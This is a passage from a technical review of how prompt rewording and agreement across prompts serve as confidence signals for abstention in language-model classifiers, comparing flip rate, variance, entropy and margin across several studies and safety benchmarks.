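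Chen and colleagues suggest that sensitive predictions are wrong more often because the inputs are atypical examples of the concept, and so harder to classify. They describe the evidence as correlational and the mechanism as unclear. Part of the association is probably a majority-vote effect. The flip rate is high when most of the other prompts produce a different label from the original prompt, and if those prompts are more accurate than chance, the original label is more likely to be wrong.

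### SenSel, a rule for abstaining on sensitive predictions

Chen and colleagues turned the correlation into an abstention method called SenSel, which works as follows:

1. Classify the input with the original prompt, correct for label bias and record the label.
2. Classify it again with each altered prompt, with the same correction.
3. Compute the flip rate and use its negative as the confidence score.
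4. Answer with the original label if the confidence is above a threshold, and abstain otherwise.

The method needs no labelled data beyond the four examples in the prompt, whereas training a separate model to decide when to abstain usually takes a lot of labelled data. The baselines were the highest label probability and the entropy of the label probabilities. The metric was the area under the F1-coverage curve (AUC), which averages the F1 score over coverages. Higher is better, unlike with AURC.

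With human-written instructions, SenSel beat the highest label probability by an average of 4.1 points on GPT-J, where the baseline scored 57.5, and by 5.0 points on GPT-Neo. Reordering the examples, which requires no instructions, gained 3.0 points on GPT-J and 1.4 on GPT-Neo. When contextual calibration replaced prototypical calibration, the gain from human-written instructions was almost the same on GPT-J, at 3.9 points, but fell to 0.8 on GPT-Neo. SenSel did worse than the baseline in the WikiQA setting where flips did not correlate with accuracy, scoring 37.7 against 39.7.

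The highest label probability and SenSel did best on different tasks. Chen and colleagues correlated each method's advantage over random abstention with the task's sensitivity, and found −0.17 for the highest label probability and +0.28 for SenSel. They explain that on a very sensitive task, the probability from any single prompt depends too much on the wording to be a good guide, while predictions flip often enough to rank the inputs by flip rate. On a stable task, most inputs tie with a flip rate of zero. This explanation is plausible, but such weak correlations across only ten datasets give it little support.

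Another limitation is that SenSel uses the alternative prompts only to decide whether to abstain. If the original prompt labels a review positive and all six alternatives label it negative, the flip rate is 100% and SenSel abstains. A majority vote would give "negative", which might well be right. The experiment shows that the extra prompts help find the original prompt's mistakes, but the same prompts could have corrected some of them.

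### Agreement across prompts as a confidence score

Later studies mostly asked whether agreement between prompts gives a reliable measure of confidence. *Strength in Numbers* (Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze, 2023) tested this on ten sets of multiple-choice questions with T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3, which came out between 2020 and 2022. The study started with human-written prompts and used a language model to generate more, to make the confidence estimates finer-grained. It proposed two scores, which *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes. One averages the log-probability of the majority answer over the prompts. The other groups the answers and measures their agreement with the Rand index, which is based on comparing pairs. These confidence estimates were better calibrated than the log-probability of the answer to a single prompt. The averaged log-probability is closer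 to a mean score, so only the Rand index score measures disagreement.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, worked with five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their method paraphrases the prompt, adds meaningless tokens to it or changes the system message (the general instruction that precedes a conversation). It can also change the temperature, which controls how random the output is. In one version, the confidence in the original answer y_0 is its weighted average similarity to the answers y_1, …, y_k under the changed inputs:

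confidence = [w_1 s(y_0, y_1) + … + w_k s(y_0, y_k)] / (w_1 + … + w_k)

The weight w_i is the similarity between the changed prompt and the original, so a loose paraphrase counts for less. For yes-or-no questions, s is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. With equal weights, the confidence is then one minus the flip rate.

One of their examples is the question "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" GPT-3 wrongly answered "No" with a probability of 92%. Repeating the question would mostly produce the same answer. But two of four paraphrases produced "Yes", with probabilities of 83% and 94%, and the other two produced "No", with 97% and 95%. The method therefore gave the original answer a confidence of 0.50. Averaging the probabilities would also have lowered the confidence. If the remaining probability in each case belonged to the opposite answer, the mean probability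 of "No" over the five wordings was 0.61.

Across four sets of questions, the method's ECE was on average about 50% lower than that of the baselines, which included repeated sampling without changes to the input. Rewording alone may not explain this reduction, because the researchers tuned both the type of change and the temperature on 30 development examples, and they report that prompt and temperature changes both contributed substantially. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the chosen temperature was above the original 0.7 in all five tuning runs, and in one run meaningless tokens were chosen over paraphrases.

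A lower ECE is also weak evidence that a confidence score is useful for abstention. Gao and colleagues measured the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which is more relevant to abstention, and their method had the highest correlation in most cases. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, the correlation was between 0.67 and 0.69. They did not test how many errors abstaining on low-confidence predictions would remove at a given coverage.

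### When rewording also creates errors

In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) looked for a confidence score that an ordinary user could compute without access to a model's probabilities. They tested three models from 2023, Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, on multiple-choice science questions. Each model rewrote each question, usually ten times, and then answered every version with no randomness. They took the most common answer as the prediction and its share of the votes (one minus the disagreement rate) as the confidence.

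They report that rewording raised AUROC by 10 to 40 percentage points in most cases. But the baseline assigned 100% confidence to every answer, so its AUROC was 0.5 by construction. A tougher comparison in the same paper used the model's probability for its answer to the original question as the baseline. These are the results on ARC-Challenge, the harder of two sets of school science questions. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so it penalises both wrong answers and poor confidence, and lower is better.

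| Model | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | One prompt's probability | 74.2% | 0.741 | 0.503 |
| Mistral 7B | Votes over rewordings | 60.2% | 0.847 | 0.509 |
| Llama 2 7B | One prompt's probability | 48.3% | 0.621 | 0.853 |
| Llama 2 7B | Votes over rewordings | 37.3% | 0.687 | 0.778 |
| Llama 2 13B | One prompt's probability | 50.8% | 0.669 | 0.704 |
| Llama 2 13B | Votes over rewordings | 44.5% | 0.721 | 0.714 |

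The votes had the higher AUROC in all nine combinations of model and question set. But they had lower accuracy in eight and a worse Brier score in seven, even though Yang and colleagues chose the best of four rewording styles for each combination.

The two AUROC values describe different predictions, so they don't show which signal is better for abstention. Rewording made the models get more questions wrong, and the rewordings are likely to disagree on these added errors. A method can therefore raise its AUROC partly by adding errors that are easy to detect. Out of 1,000 questions, Mistral 7B gets 258 wrong with the original wording and 398 wrong with the vote. Even if 80% of the withheld answers were errors, the user would have to withhold about 258 of the vote's answers to bring the error rate among the rest down to 25.8%, which is the original wording's error rate with no answers withheld.

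Some of the rewordings also changed the content of the question. One original question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the correct option is saliva in the mouth. The longest rewording mentions "enzyme secretion", which could steer a model towards one of the two options that begin with "Enzymes". Yang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question.

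They also explain why votes can work as a confidence score. Let z be the logit difference between the two leading answers at the average of the model's internal representations over all rewordings. Suppose each rewording adds noise to z that follows a standard logistic distribution. The leading answer wins a vote whenever z plus the noise is positive, and the probability of that is

1 / (1 + exp(−z))

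With enough rewordings, the share of votes for the leading answer recovers its softmax probability at the average representation, which the provider keeps hidden. The researchers tested Mistral 7B on ARC-Challenge and found the noise close to logistic, as they had assumed.

If this model is right, rewording the prompt helps a user who sees only answers more than a developer who already has the scores. When the noise is the same for every input, the disagreement rate depends only on z, so it ranks inputs exactly as a confidence score computed from z would. Disagreement could add information to that score only if rewording moved some inputs' logits more than others'.

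Another way to get several answers is to ask the original question repeatedly with random sampling. For Llama 2 13B, this gave an AUROC of 0.753 on ARC-Challenge. Adding rewordings to the random sampling lowered the AUROC to between 0.669 and 0.743, depending on the style, and also lowered it on the other two question sets. The best rewordings without random sampling reached 0.784, slightly better than repeated sampling alone. For Mistral 7B, repeated sampling reached only 0.600, and rewording helped a great deal. How much rewording adds depends on how much the model's answers already vary under one wording.

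### Sensitivity and low confidence

If sensitive predictions are simply the ones with low confidence, prompt variance may find the right inputs and still be redundant. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, found a close link between the two. They ran eight open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, with 12 templates on four sets of tasks: commonsense questions, science questions, mathematics and programming. Their sensitivity score for an input is the share of pairs of templates in which one gives a correct answer and the other a wrong one. If c of the 12 templates are correct, the score is

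c × (12 − c) / 66

since there are 66 pairs. One wrong answer out of 12 gives 0.17, and three give 0.41.

An operator cannot use this score to abstain, because computing it requires the true answers. The score is zero when all 12 templates give wrong answers, even if those answers differ, as they can on a multiple-choice question. It is 0.17 whether one template is wrong or 11 are. "Low sensitivity" here therefore means that the templates are right or wrong together, which is not quite what the flip rate or the disagreement rate measures.

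To study how sensitivity relates to confidence, Zhuo and colleagues averaged the probability of the most likely token over the 12 templates, using three of the models and the commonsense questions. In all three models, this average was highest for the least sensitive questions and fell as sensitivity rose. They conclude that prompt sensitivity is essentially a reflection of the model's confidence. This supports the idea that sensitive predictions are uncertain, but the model's ordinary probabilities might also have identified them.

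Other results in the study show that low sensitivity does not always mean reliability. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4o solved 79.8% on average with a sensitivity of 0.15, while Llama 3 70B solved 70.8% with a sensitivity of 0.07. Llama 3 tended to fail the hard problems under every template, whereas GPT-4o often solved them under some.

Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced sensitivity in the Qwen1.5 models on science questions, even where it did not significantly improve accuracy. If this sensitivity score falls while average accuracy stays the same, errors must have become more concentrated on questions that most or all templates get wrong. The predictions then look more stable, but disagreement between templates identifies fewer of the errors.

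### Spreading a fixed number of answers over paraphrases

Comparing ten prompts with one doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the different wordings or just from running the model more often. Cox and colleagues therefore fixed the total number of answers. When the total was six, they sampled six answers to one phrasing, three answers to each of two, two answers to each of three, or one answer to each of six. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 factual questions from Natural Questions. They tested a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 2023, the latter in both its base form and the chat form trained further on human feedback.

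The answers were free text, so Cox and colleagues turned each into a vector, placing similar answers close together, and used the total variance over all dimensions as the uncertainty score. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the score's AUROC rose from 79.0% with six answers to one phrasing to 84.9% with one answer to each of six phrasings. Even 12 answers to a single phrasing reached only 83.5%. On Natural Questions, the gain with six answers was smaller, from 66.8% to 69.6%.

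The results for 12 answers on TriviaQA show how much the benefit depends on the model:

| Phrasings × answers to each | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 83.5 | 87.5 | 79.2 |
| 2 × 6 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 81.8 |
| 3 × 4 | 86.4 | 88.1 | 82.8 |
| 4 × 3 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 82.5 |
| 6 × 2 | 86.4 | 88.1 | 83.6 |

The base model gained 0.6 points and the chat model 4.4. On Natural Questions, the base model gained almost nothing and the chat model 5.0 points. Cox and colleagues conclude that the base model was already well calibrated on individual phrasings and that later training may have tied the chat model's answers more closely to particular wordings. Consistent with this, differences between phrasings accounted for 38% of the chat model's variance on TriviaQA and 34% of the base model's, with two phrasings and six answers to each. Sampling noise alone would produce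 about 17%. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests why paraphrases might help with the chat models that developers usually deploy.

Among the older studies, this is the cleanest evidence that changing the wording adds information, because the number of answers stays the same. Cox and colleagues also report that paraphrasing improved the ranking without lowering accuracy, unlike raising the temperature. Their study covers open-ended question answering, however, and the result may not apply to classification. When a model writes free text, its uncertainty can be estimated only from samples, and six samples give a rough estimate. If a classifier's label scores are available, one run of each prompt gives the whole distribution over its labels.

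The variation between phrasings was no more informative than the variation within them. With 12 GPT-3.5 answers on TriviaQA, the between-phrasing part alone had an AUROC of 83.4 to 87.0 and the within-phrasing part 84.9 to 86.9, depending on the split. The total variation did slightly better than either part. Asking the question in different ways helped, but these results don't support scoring only the disagreement between phrasings.

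### Newer models

There is less evidence from models released since 2025, and it is less consistent. Taparia and colleagues' paraphrasing result with Gemma 3 agrees with the older findings. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compared paraphrasing with repeated sampling on models including GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and neither method was consistently better.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measured how paraphrasing changed answers to school mathematics problems. For GPT-4.1, which solved 94.4% of the original problems, 4.4% of the correct answers turned wrong and 12.5% of the wrong answers turned right. Wrong answers were almost three times as likely to switch between right and wrong, but there were far more correct answers. On 1,000 such problems, those rates would mean about 42 correct answers turning wrong and seven wrong answers turning right. Withholding an accurate model's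 unstable answers can thus mean withholding mostly correct ones. These counts leave out wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers, so the share of unstable answers that were wrong would be somewhat higher than they suggest.

Strong models also leave few errors to study. Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode on, solved 99.3% of the problems. All of its errors became correct under paraphrase, but that figure can reflect only one or two problems. Weaker models showed the opposite pattern to GPT-4.1. For Llama 3 8B, 26.2% of correct answers became wrong and only 6.1% of wrong answers became correct, as expected from a model that usually fails whatever the wording.

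### The missing baseline

Most of these studies compared methods that use several prompts with the model's confidence on one prompt. The baseline for SenSel was a single prompt's probabilities. Portillo Wightman and colleagues used a single log-probability, and Yang and colleagues used the model's confidence in its answer to the original question. Gao and colleagues and Cox and colleagues also included repeated sampling, but only from one prompt. Beating these baselines shows that additional prompts carry information about errors, but not that variance is the best way to extract it.

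The same runs also give a mean score, and its distance from 0.5 is an alternative signal of uncertainty. In 2026, Weng and colleagues compared this signal with prompt variance for a classifier, on the same predictions and at the same coverage, which none of the older studies had done.

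## Prompt variance compared with entropy and margin

Weng and colleagues ran this comparison on seven open vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen3-VL and one model each from the InternVL3.5, Gemma 3, MiniCPM-V and Llama 3.2 families. The inputs came from two safety benchmarks, the test portion of UnsafeBench (2,037 inputs, 38% unsafe) and HoliSafe-Bench (4,031 inputs, 43% unsafe), whose labels apply to an image and a text query taken together. Each model scored every input under all 15 templates without random sampling, so a model's scores for the same input differ only because of the templates. Many of the results are counts out of the 14 model-benchmark pairs.

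### Mistakes among the most variable inputs

Across the 14 pairs of model and benchmark, the average standard deviation of an input's scores over the 15 prompts ranged from 0.16 for the largest Qwen model on UnsafeBench to 0.30 for Llama on HoliSafe-Bench. Within each pair, Weng and colleagues compared the tenth of inputs whose scores varied least with the tenth whose scores varied most. They measured the mistake rate, which is the share of the 15 prompts that give an input the wrong label at a threshold of 0.5. The most variable tenth had the higher mistake rate in all 14 pairs. The gap was widest for InternVL on HoliSafe-Bench, where the rate rose from 13.0% to 52.1%, and narrowest for Llama on the same benchmark, where it rose from 39.8% to 48.1%.

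This result might have come from pooling three styles of instruction, so the researchers repeated the comparison within each family of five prompts. The gap was positive on all 14 pairs in every family. They also checked whether the variation came from probability shifting to words other than the two labels. When they sorted inputs by how much the combined probability of the two labels varied, the mistake rate was higher in the most variable tenth on only seven of the 14 pairs, about what chance would give. The association therefore comes from shifts in the balance between "unsafe" and "safe".

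A model's average variance does not reliably indicate how informative its variance is. Llama had some of the highest standard deviations but the smallest gaps in mistake rate, 13 and 8 percentage points on the two benchmarks. The largest Qwen model had the lowest standard deviations, but its gaps were 28 and 31 points.

### How much of the gap is arithmetic

Part of the gap results from how it is measured, because the mistake rate and the variance both depend on how evenly the prompts split. Let d be an input's disagreement rate. The mistake rate is d if the majority of prompts give the right label and 1 − d if the majority is wrong. An input that splits the 15 prompts eight to seven therefore has a mistake rate of 47% if the majority is right and 53% if it is wrong. A group of such inputs has a mistake rate of about 50% whatever the true labels are. In the most variable tenth of inputs,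 the rates for all 14 pairs were between 44% and 53%.

A better question is whether the majority vote is more often wrong on the variable inputs. Weng and colleagues do not report this, but their published rates are enough to estimate it. Let w be 1 if the majority is wrong about an input and 0 if it is right. Then

mistake rate = d + w(1 − 2d)

Averaging both sides over a group of inputs and rearranging gives

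majority vote's error = (mistake rate − disagreement rate) / (1 − 2 × disagreement rate)

For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HoliSafe-Bench, the most variable tenth has a mistake rate of 0.514 and a disagreement rate of 0.404, so the vote's error is 0.110 / 0.192, or 57%. In the least variable tenth the prompts never disagree, and the vote's error is simply the mistake rate, 15%. The same calculation for every pair gives these estimates:

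| Model | UnsafeBench, least variable tenth | UnsafeBench, most variable tenth | HoliSafe-Bench, least variable tenth | HoliSafe-Bench, most variable tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 25% | 51% | 15% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16% | 35% | 15% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 16% | 31% | 17% | 43% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18% | 45% | 13% | 58% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17% | 39% | 30% | 39% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 17% | 38% | 25% | 50% |
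| Llama-3.2-11B | 27% | 32% | 37% | 42% |

The vote is still wrong more often in the most variable tenth of inputs on every pair, with an average error of 44% against 20%, but the strength of this association varies a great deal between models. A tenth of UnsafeBench is about 204 inputs, so the difference between 27% and 32% for Llama is no larger than expected by chance.

The calculation also shows how much the mistake rate exaggerates the effect. If the small Qwen model's vote had been wrong on 15% of HoliSafe-Bench inputs in both tenths, its mistake rate would still have risen between them by 28 of the 36 points that Weng and colleagues observed. Across the 14 pairs, the same calculation accounts for 69% to 92% of the gap in mistake rates.

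These estimates are averages that weight each input in proportion to 1 − 2d. An input with a unanimous vote gets full weight, and one that splits eight to seven gets a fifteenth of that, so the figures for the most variable tenth mostly describe its less evenly split inputs. The majority vote can also differ from the prediction an operator would get by averaging the scores. If eight prompts score a picture at 0.55 and seven score it at 0.05, the majority vote is "unsafe", but the mean score is 0.32, which gives "safe".

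A rule that abstains when variance is high can miss borderline inputs. For MiniCPM on UnsafeBench, the disagreement rate was 17% even among the tenth of inputs whose scores varied least. Prompts can disagree on an input only if its scores fall on both sides of 0.5, so when those scores also vary little, they must all be close to 0.5. Such inputs resemble the picture that scored 0.52 under every template, and the rule would answer them first.

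### Three signals for the same predictions

For the abstention test, Weng and colleagues took the label from the mean score in every case and compared three ways of choosing which labels to withhold:

- the standard deviation of the 15 scores
- the entropy of the mean score
- the margin of a single prompt, the one with the lowest NLL on the UnsafeBench training data, with a small margin counting as high uncertainty

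They used each signal to withhold the most uncertain inputs, at eight coverages from 100% down to 50%, and computed the error rate, NLL and ECE of the remaining predictions. They report the number of pairs on which each signal gave the lowest value, with ties counted as wins for every signal involved.

Entropy was most often the best signal on all four measures of retained error (error at 95% and 90% coverage, and AURC from 50% and from 90% upwards), leading in 7 to 11 of the 14 pairs. The single prompt's margin was most often best on all three measures of ECE, leading in 8 to 11 pairs. No signal was clearly best on NLL. Margin led at 95% coverage, margin and standard deviation tied at 90% with five pairs each, and margin and entropy tied on the AURC from 90% upwards with six each.

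The standard deviation was not the sole leader on any of the ten measures. But in an earlier version of the paper, with slightly different counts, it had the lowest retained error on four to six pairs, depending on the measure, while the margin had the lowest on one at most. Weng and colleagues conclude that variance is useful for diagnosing fragility but is not generally a better score for abstention.

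### Why the winner depends on the measure

The paper does not explain why entropy does better on one measure and margin on another, but the definitions of the measures suggest a reason. Retained error counts wrong labels regardless of confidence. The easiest way to reduce it is to withhold inputs with a mean score near 0.5, because about half of their labels are likely to be wrong, and entropy selects exactly those inputs.

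Withholding the same inputs barely changes the average NLL. A score of 0.5 gives an NLL of 0.69 whichever label is true, and the mean score's NLL, averaged over the 14 pairs, was 0.68. On three of the HoliSafe-Bench pairs, those of Gemma and the two larger Qwen models, the mean score's NLL was between 0.73 and 0.90, so withholding inputs that score near 0.5 raises the NLL of the rest. To lower it, a rule has to withhold confident mistakes, since a wrong label at 95% confidence gives an NLL of 3.0.

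Withholding predictions can also make ECE worse. If half of the inputs that score 0.5 are unsafe, those scores are perfectly calibrated, and withholding them gives more weight to miscalibrated scores.

A made-up case shows all three effects. Suppose the filter gives 200 pictures a mean score of 0.5, and half of them are unsafe. It gives another 800 a mean score of 0.95, but only 600 of those are unsafe. The operator can withhold 100 pictures. One rule withholds 100 from the group at 0.5. Another withholds 100 from the group at 0.95, including 40 of the 200 safe pictures that the filter confidently misclassified.

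| Measure on the published decisions | No abstention | 100 withheld at 0.5 | 100 withheld at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30.0% | 27.8% | 28.9% |
| NLL | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| ECE | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The rule that withholds pictures with scores near 0.5 has the lowest error rate and the highest NLL and ECE. A single prompt's margin may sometimes act like the other rule. The margin is small whenever that prompt's score is near 0.5, even if the other 14 prompts give scores that pull the mean far from 0.5. Margin-based abstention would then remove inputs across the whole range of mean scores, including some confident mistakes.

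However, winning on ECE does not show that the margin is good at choosing which pictures to withhold. In this example, withholding 100 pictures at random would leave the ECE at about 0.16 and the NLL at about 0.77, which is better than withholding the undecided ones. The three-way comparison did not include a random rule, so the margin may have won some pairs simply because it raised the ECE less than entropy did.

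Researchers had already treated accuracy and calibration as separate aims of abstention. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as calibrated if, among the inputs that it answers with a score of α, a share α really has the label:

P(label = 1 | score = α, answered) = α

Fisch and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is probably correct, so a rule that aims at accuracy may release it, but the doctor needs to know that the risk is 30%. They trained a separate model to reject inputs whose stated probabilities were unreliable. This reduced calibration error among the answered inputs by 18% to 25% compared with ordinary rules such as abstaining on low confidence.

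For the picture filter, the choice depends on how the operator uses the output. If the website only blocks or publishes pictures, retained error is what matters, and entropy has the best record on it. If another system uses the scores as probabilities, abstaining based on entropy could make them less reliable.

### What the win counts conceal

A win count does not show how large the differences were. At 90% coverage on UnsafeBench, a signal can win the pair by catching one more error than its rivals, which lowers the retained error by 0.05 percentage points.

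The table of vote errors allows a rough estimate of how much another signal could have improved on variance. At 90% coverage, a variance rule withholds the most variable tenth of items, and the vote was wrong on about 44% of them. If the mean score's labels were wrong equally often, a signal whose withheld tenth was 50% wrong would lower the error on the retained items by only about 0.7 points more than variance does. Because so few items are withheld, no plausible signal could have beaten variance by much on average.

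Some of the leads could also be due to chance. If two signals were equally good and the pairs were independent, one or the other would win at least 9 of 14 pairs about 42% of the time, and at least 11 about 6% of the time. The pairs are not independent, because all seven models classified the same inputs. The measures are not independent either, because the AURC from 90% upwards largely repeats the two single-coverage results. It equals half the error at 95% coverage plus a quarter each of the errors at 90% and 100%.

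Entropy also had an advantage in the design, because it is computed from the same mean score that makes the predictions. If that mean were the true probability that an input is unsafe, given all 15 of the model's scores, its distance from 0.5 would determine the probability of error, and neither of the other signals could be expected to do better. Calibration alone would not ensure this, because inputs with the same mean score could still differ in their risk of error, and the spread of the scores might show which are riskier. The comparison is still fair for an operator who predicts from the mean, since entropy then takes no extra computation, but it does not show which signal best finds the mistakes of a filter that still predicts from one prompt.

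*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) points out that with two labels, entropy depends only on the absolute difference between the logits, so entropy and margin computed from the same score rank inputs identically. Weng and colleagues' entropy and margin differ because they compute entropy from the average of 15 prompts and margin from a single prompt. "Entropy beats margin" here means that the average of 15 prompts is better than a single prompt at finding mistakes in the averaged prediction.

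The choice of that single prompt further weakens the comparison. For Gemma and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was the template with an AUROC below 0.5, and it supplied the margin for four of the 14 pairs. Such a prompt is an odd choice for measuring confidence, although a low AUROC does not by itself make the margin worthless, because reversing a score does not change its distance from 0.5. A prompt chosen for how well it ranked examples might have given a lower retained error.

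### The size of the difference

Maheshwari and Raina (2026) report effect sizes for another kind of classifier in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They tested TinyMU, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about audio recordings. They asked it each of 1,187 questions four times, with the four options in a different order each time, and averaged each option's probability across the four runs. The averaged prediction was correct 59.2% of the time.

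They then ranked these predictions by three quantities from the entropy decomposition: the entropy of the mean prediction, the average of the entropies for each version of the question, and the mutual information, which measures disagreement between the versions. They scored each ranking by the area under the curve of error on the retained predictions against coverage, where lower is better.

| Signal | Area | Share of the possible improvement over random |
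|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 0.098 | 100% |
| Average within-version entropy | 0.261 | 47% |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.264 | 46% |
| Mutual information | 0.306 | 33% |
| Random ranking | 0.407 | 0% |

The last column, calculated from the published areas, places each signal on a scale from a random ranking to a perfect one. Disagreement alone was informative about errors, but clearly less so than the entropy of the mean, which is the sum of disagreement and the within-version entropy. Adding disagreement to the within-version entropy did not improve the ranking, and the difference between 0.261 and 0.264 is too small to show that it made the ranking worse.

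Maheshwari and Raina explain that the versions often disagreed on questions that the average still answered correctly. Changing the order of the options moved probability between them without changing which had the most overall, so a rule based on disagreement withheld those correct answers. The pattern was the same when they slightly altered the recording instead of reordering the options. When they renamed the options, the average was right only 42.7% of the time, and mutual information, with an area of 0.576, was no better than random. The study covers one small model, and reordering options is not the same as rewording an instruction. But it keeps the predictions fixed, as Weng and colleagues did, and disagreement was again the weaker signal.

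Theory may explain why disagreement adds so little once the scores have been averaged. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, analyse a simulated classifier with M members. Each member's logit is the sum of three parts: a push towards the true label, a disturbance shared by all members, and the member's own noise. In some cases the members' own noise is larger than usual. A wide spread of logits is a sign of such a case, so it appears to predict error.

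Averaging removes most of the danger that the spread warns about. If each member's noise has variance τ², the noise in the average has variance τ²/M. More members make it easier to tell a noisy case from a quiet one, but they also make the noise matter less. Bernardino and Aparicio prove that, for a given average logit, knowing which kind of case it is can change the probability of error by at most

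0.23 × (τ_1² − τ_0²) / (M s²)

where τ_1² and τ_0² are the noise variances in noisy and quiet cases, and s² is the variance of the shared disturbance. Take one of their settings, with τ_0 = 0.3, τ_1 = 0.9 and s = 0.5. The limit is 22 percentage points with three members and 4.4 points with 15. The shared disturbance has no such limit. It moves all the logits together, so it does not show up in the spread, and averaging does not remove it.

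The proof covers classifiers that average logits. For classifiers that average probabilities, as in Weng and colleagues' test, Bernardino and Aparicio ran simulations with 3 to 50 members. Across 40 settings, the share of all errors found was 13 to 65 percentage points lower when checking the 10% of cases with the most disagreement than when checking the 10% with the highest entropy of the mean. A score that combined the average with the spread, using the simulation's true parameters, found at most 3.7 percentage points more of the errors than entropy alone.

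The direction of this result is more useful than its size, because the simulated classifiers were wrong on only 2% to 10% of cases in those settings, whereas typical single prompts in Weng and colleagues' study were wrong on 25% to 50%. In a simulated setting with 15% errors and three members, the shortfall was only 12 points. The simulation also assumes that the members' own noise is independent, but one model's outputs on 15 templates may shift together. If they do, averaging cancels less of the noise than the formula implies, and the spread could remain more useful than the simulation suggests.

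### Why SenSel gave a different answer

SenSel, which abstains when rewording the prompt changes the label, outperformed the model's confidence in most of Chen and colleagues' tests. The two studies compared different things, so this need not contradict the results above. Chen and colleagues took both their predictions and the confidence signals they compared with SenSel from one base prompt, whereas Weng and colleagues computed entropy from an average over all 15 prompts.

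SenSel's signal is also closer to an average than to a variance, because with two labels the flip rate is the share of the other prompts that give the opposite label. If the base prompt is the only one of 15 that labels a picture unsafe, the flip rate is 100%, but the variance of the 15 labels is 0.06, a quarter of its maximum. A variance rule would rank this picture as fairly certain, although the base prompt's label is probably wrong.

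The two findings are therefore compatible. SenSel's success shows that other prompts carry information about one prompt's mistakes. The later comparison indicates that an average is a better way to use that information than the spread, at least for reducing wrong labels. Other differences between the studies could also matter, since Chen and colleagues used text models from 2021, put labelled examples in the prompt, corrected for label bias and included tasks with up to 14 labels.

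How much the extra prompts add probably depends on how good a single prompt's confidence is. Weng and colleagues' models were badly overconfident. For each pair, the template with the median NLL of the 15 had an average confidence 18 to 34 percentage points above its accuracy. For Gemma on UnsafeBench, 94.5% of that template's errors had a confidence above 0.9. Abstaining on low confidence under such a prompt means ranking inputs by small differences between extreme scores, most of which an operator would read as near-certainty.

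Sadanandan and Behzadan found confidence more informative in MedGemma, a medical vision-language model. They trained it further to be accurate and to answer reworded questions consistently, then asked it yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. It answered 91.4% of 861 questions correctly on a hospital dataset that the training had not covered. Entropy from a single run predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.86, and predicted which answers would change under about five rewordings with an AUROC of 0.82. The researchers explain both results by the answer's distance from the threshold, since a small shift in the logits can reverse only an answer already close to it.

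When the operator answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy, the error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3%, and only 5.7% of the remaining answers changed under rewording. For a model like this one, entropy from a single run can be used to identify many of the answers that rewording would change, but not all of them, as an AUROC of 0.82 implies. The study did not test whether abstaining on the answers that changed under rewording would have removed more errors.

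Neither Chen and colleagues nor Weng and colleagues ran the experiment that would best suit an operator who wants to keep an existing prompt. That experiment would hold the prompt's labels fixed, run the alternative prompts, and compare the flip rate with the average probability that those prompts give to the existing label. Both signals need the same runs, but the average probability distinguishes a prompt that rejects the label while giving it a probability of 0.49 from one that gives it 0.01, whereas the flip rate counts both as flips.

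## Errors on which the prompts agree

If the filter scores a harmless photograph of kitchen knives at 0.97 under all 15 templates, variance, entropy and margin will all fail to flag the mistake. This is a shared error, a wrong label that all or nearly all of the prompts give. These signals can therefore detect fewer of the classifier's errors when more of those errors are shared.

### Correlated votes

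Agreement among judges is reassuring when they make mistakes independently. If each of 15 independent judges mislabels 30% of pictures, the majority is wrong on only 5%, and all 15 are wrong on about one in 70 million. But 15 prompt templates all run on the same model weights, so they are more like one judge answering the same question 15 times.

Let e be the error rate of a typical prompt and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two prompts. The share of the K prompts that mislabel a picture then has a variance of

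e(1 − e) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

which is the variance that K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent prompts would give. With a correlation of 0.5, 15 prompts are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of prompts is worth more than two.

Suppose that on half of the pictures all the prompts give the same label, which is wrong 30% of the time. On the other half, each prompt is also wrong 30% of the time, but independently of the others. The correlation is again 0.5. A vote among 15 prompts is wrong on 30% of the first half and 5% of the second, or 17.5% overall. A vote among 1,000 prompts is still wrong on 15% overall, because extra prompts can only remove errors from the second half. Abstaining on high variance would raise the error rate on the remaining pictures, because it would withhold pictures from the second half, where voting has already corrected most of the mistakes. Real classifiers are less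 extreme, and the majority vote in the safety study was wrong more often on the variable inputs.

### Unanimous mistakes in the safety study

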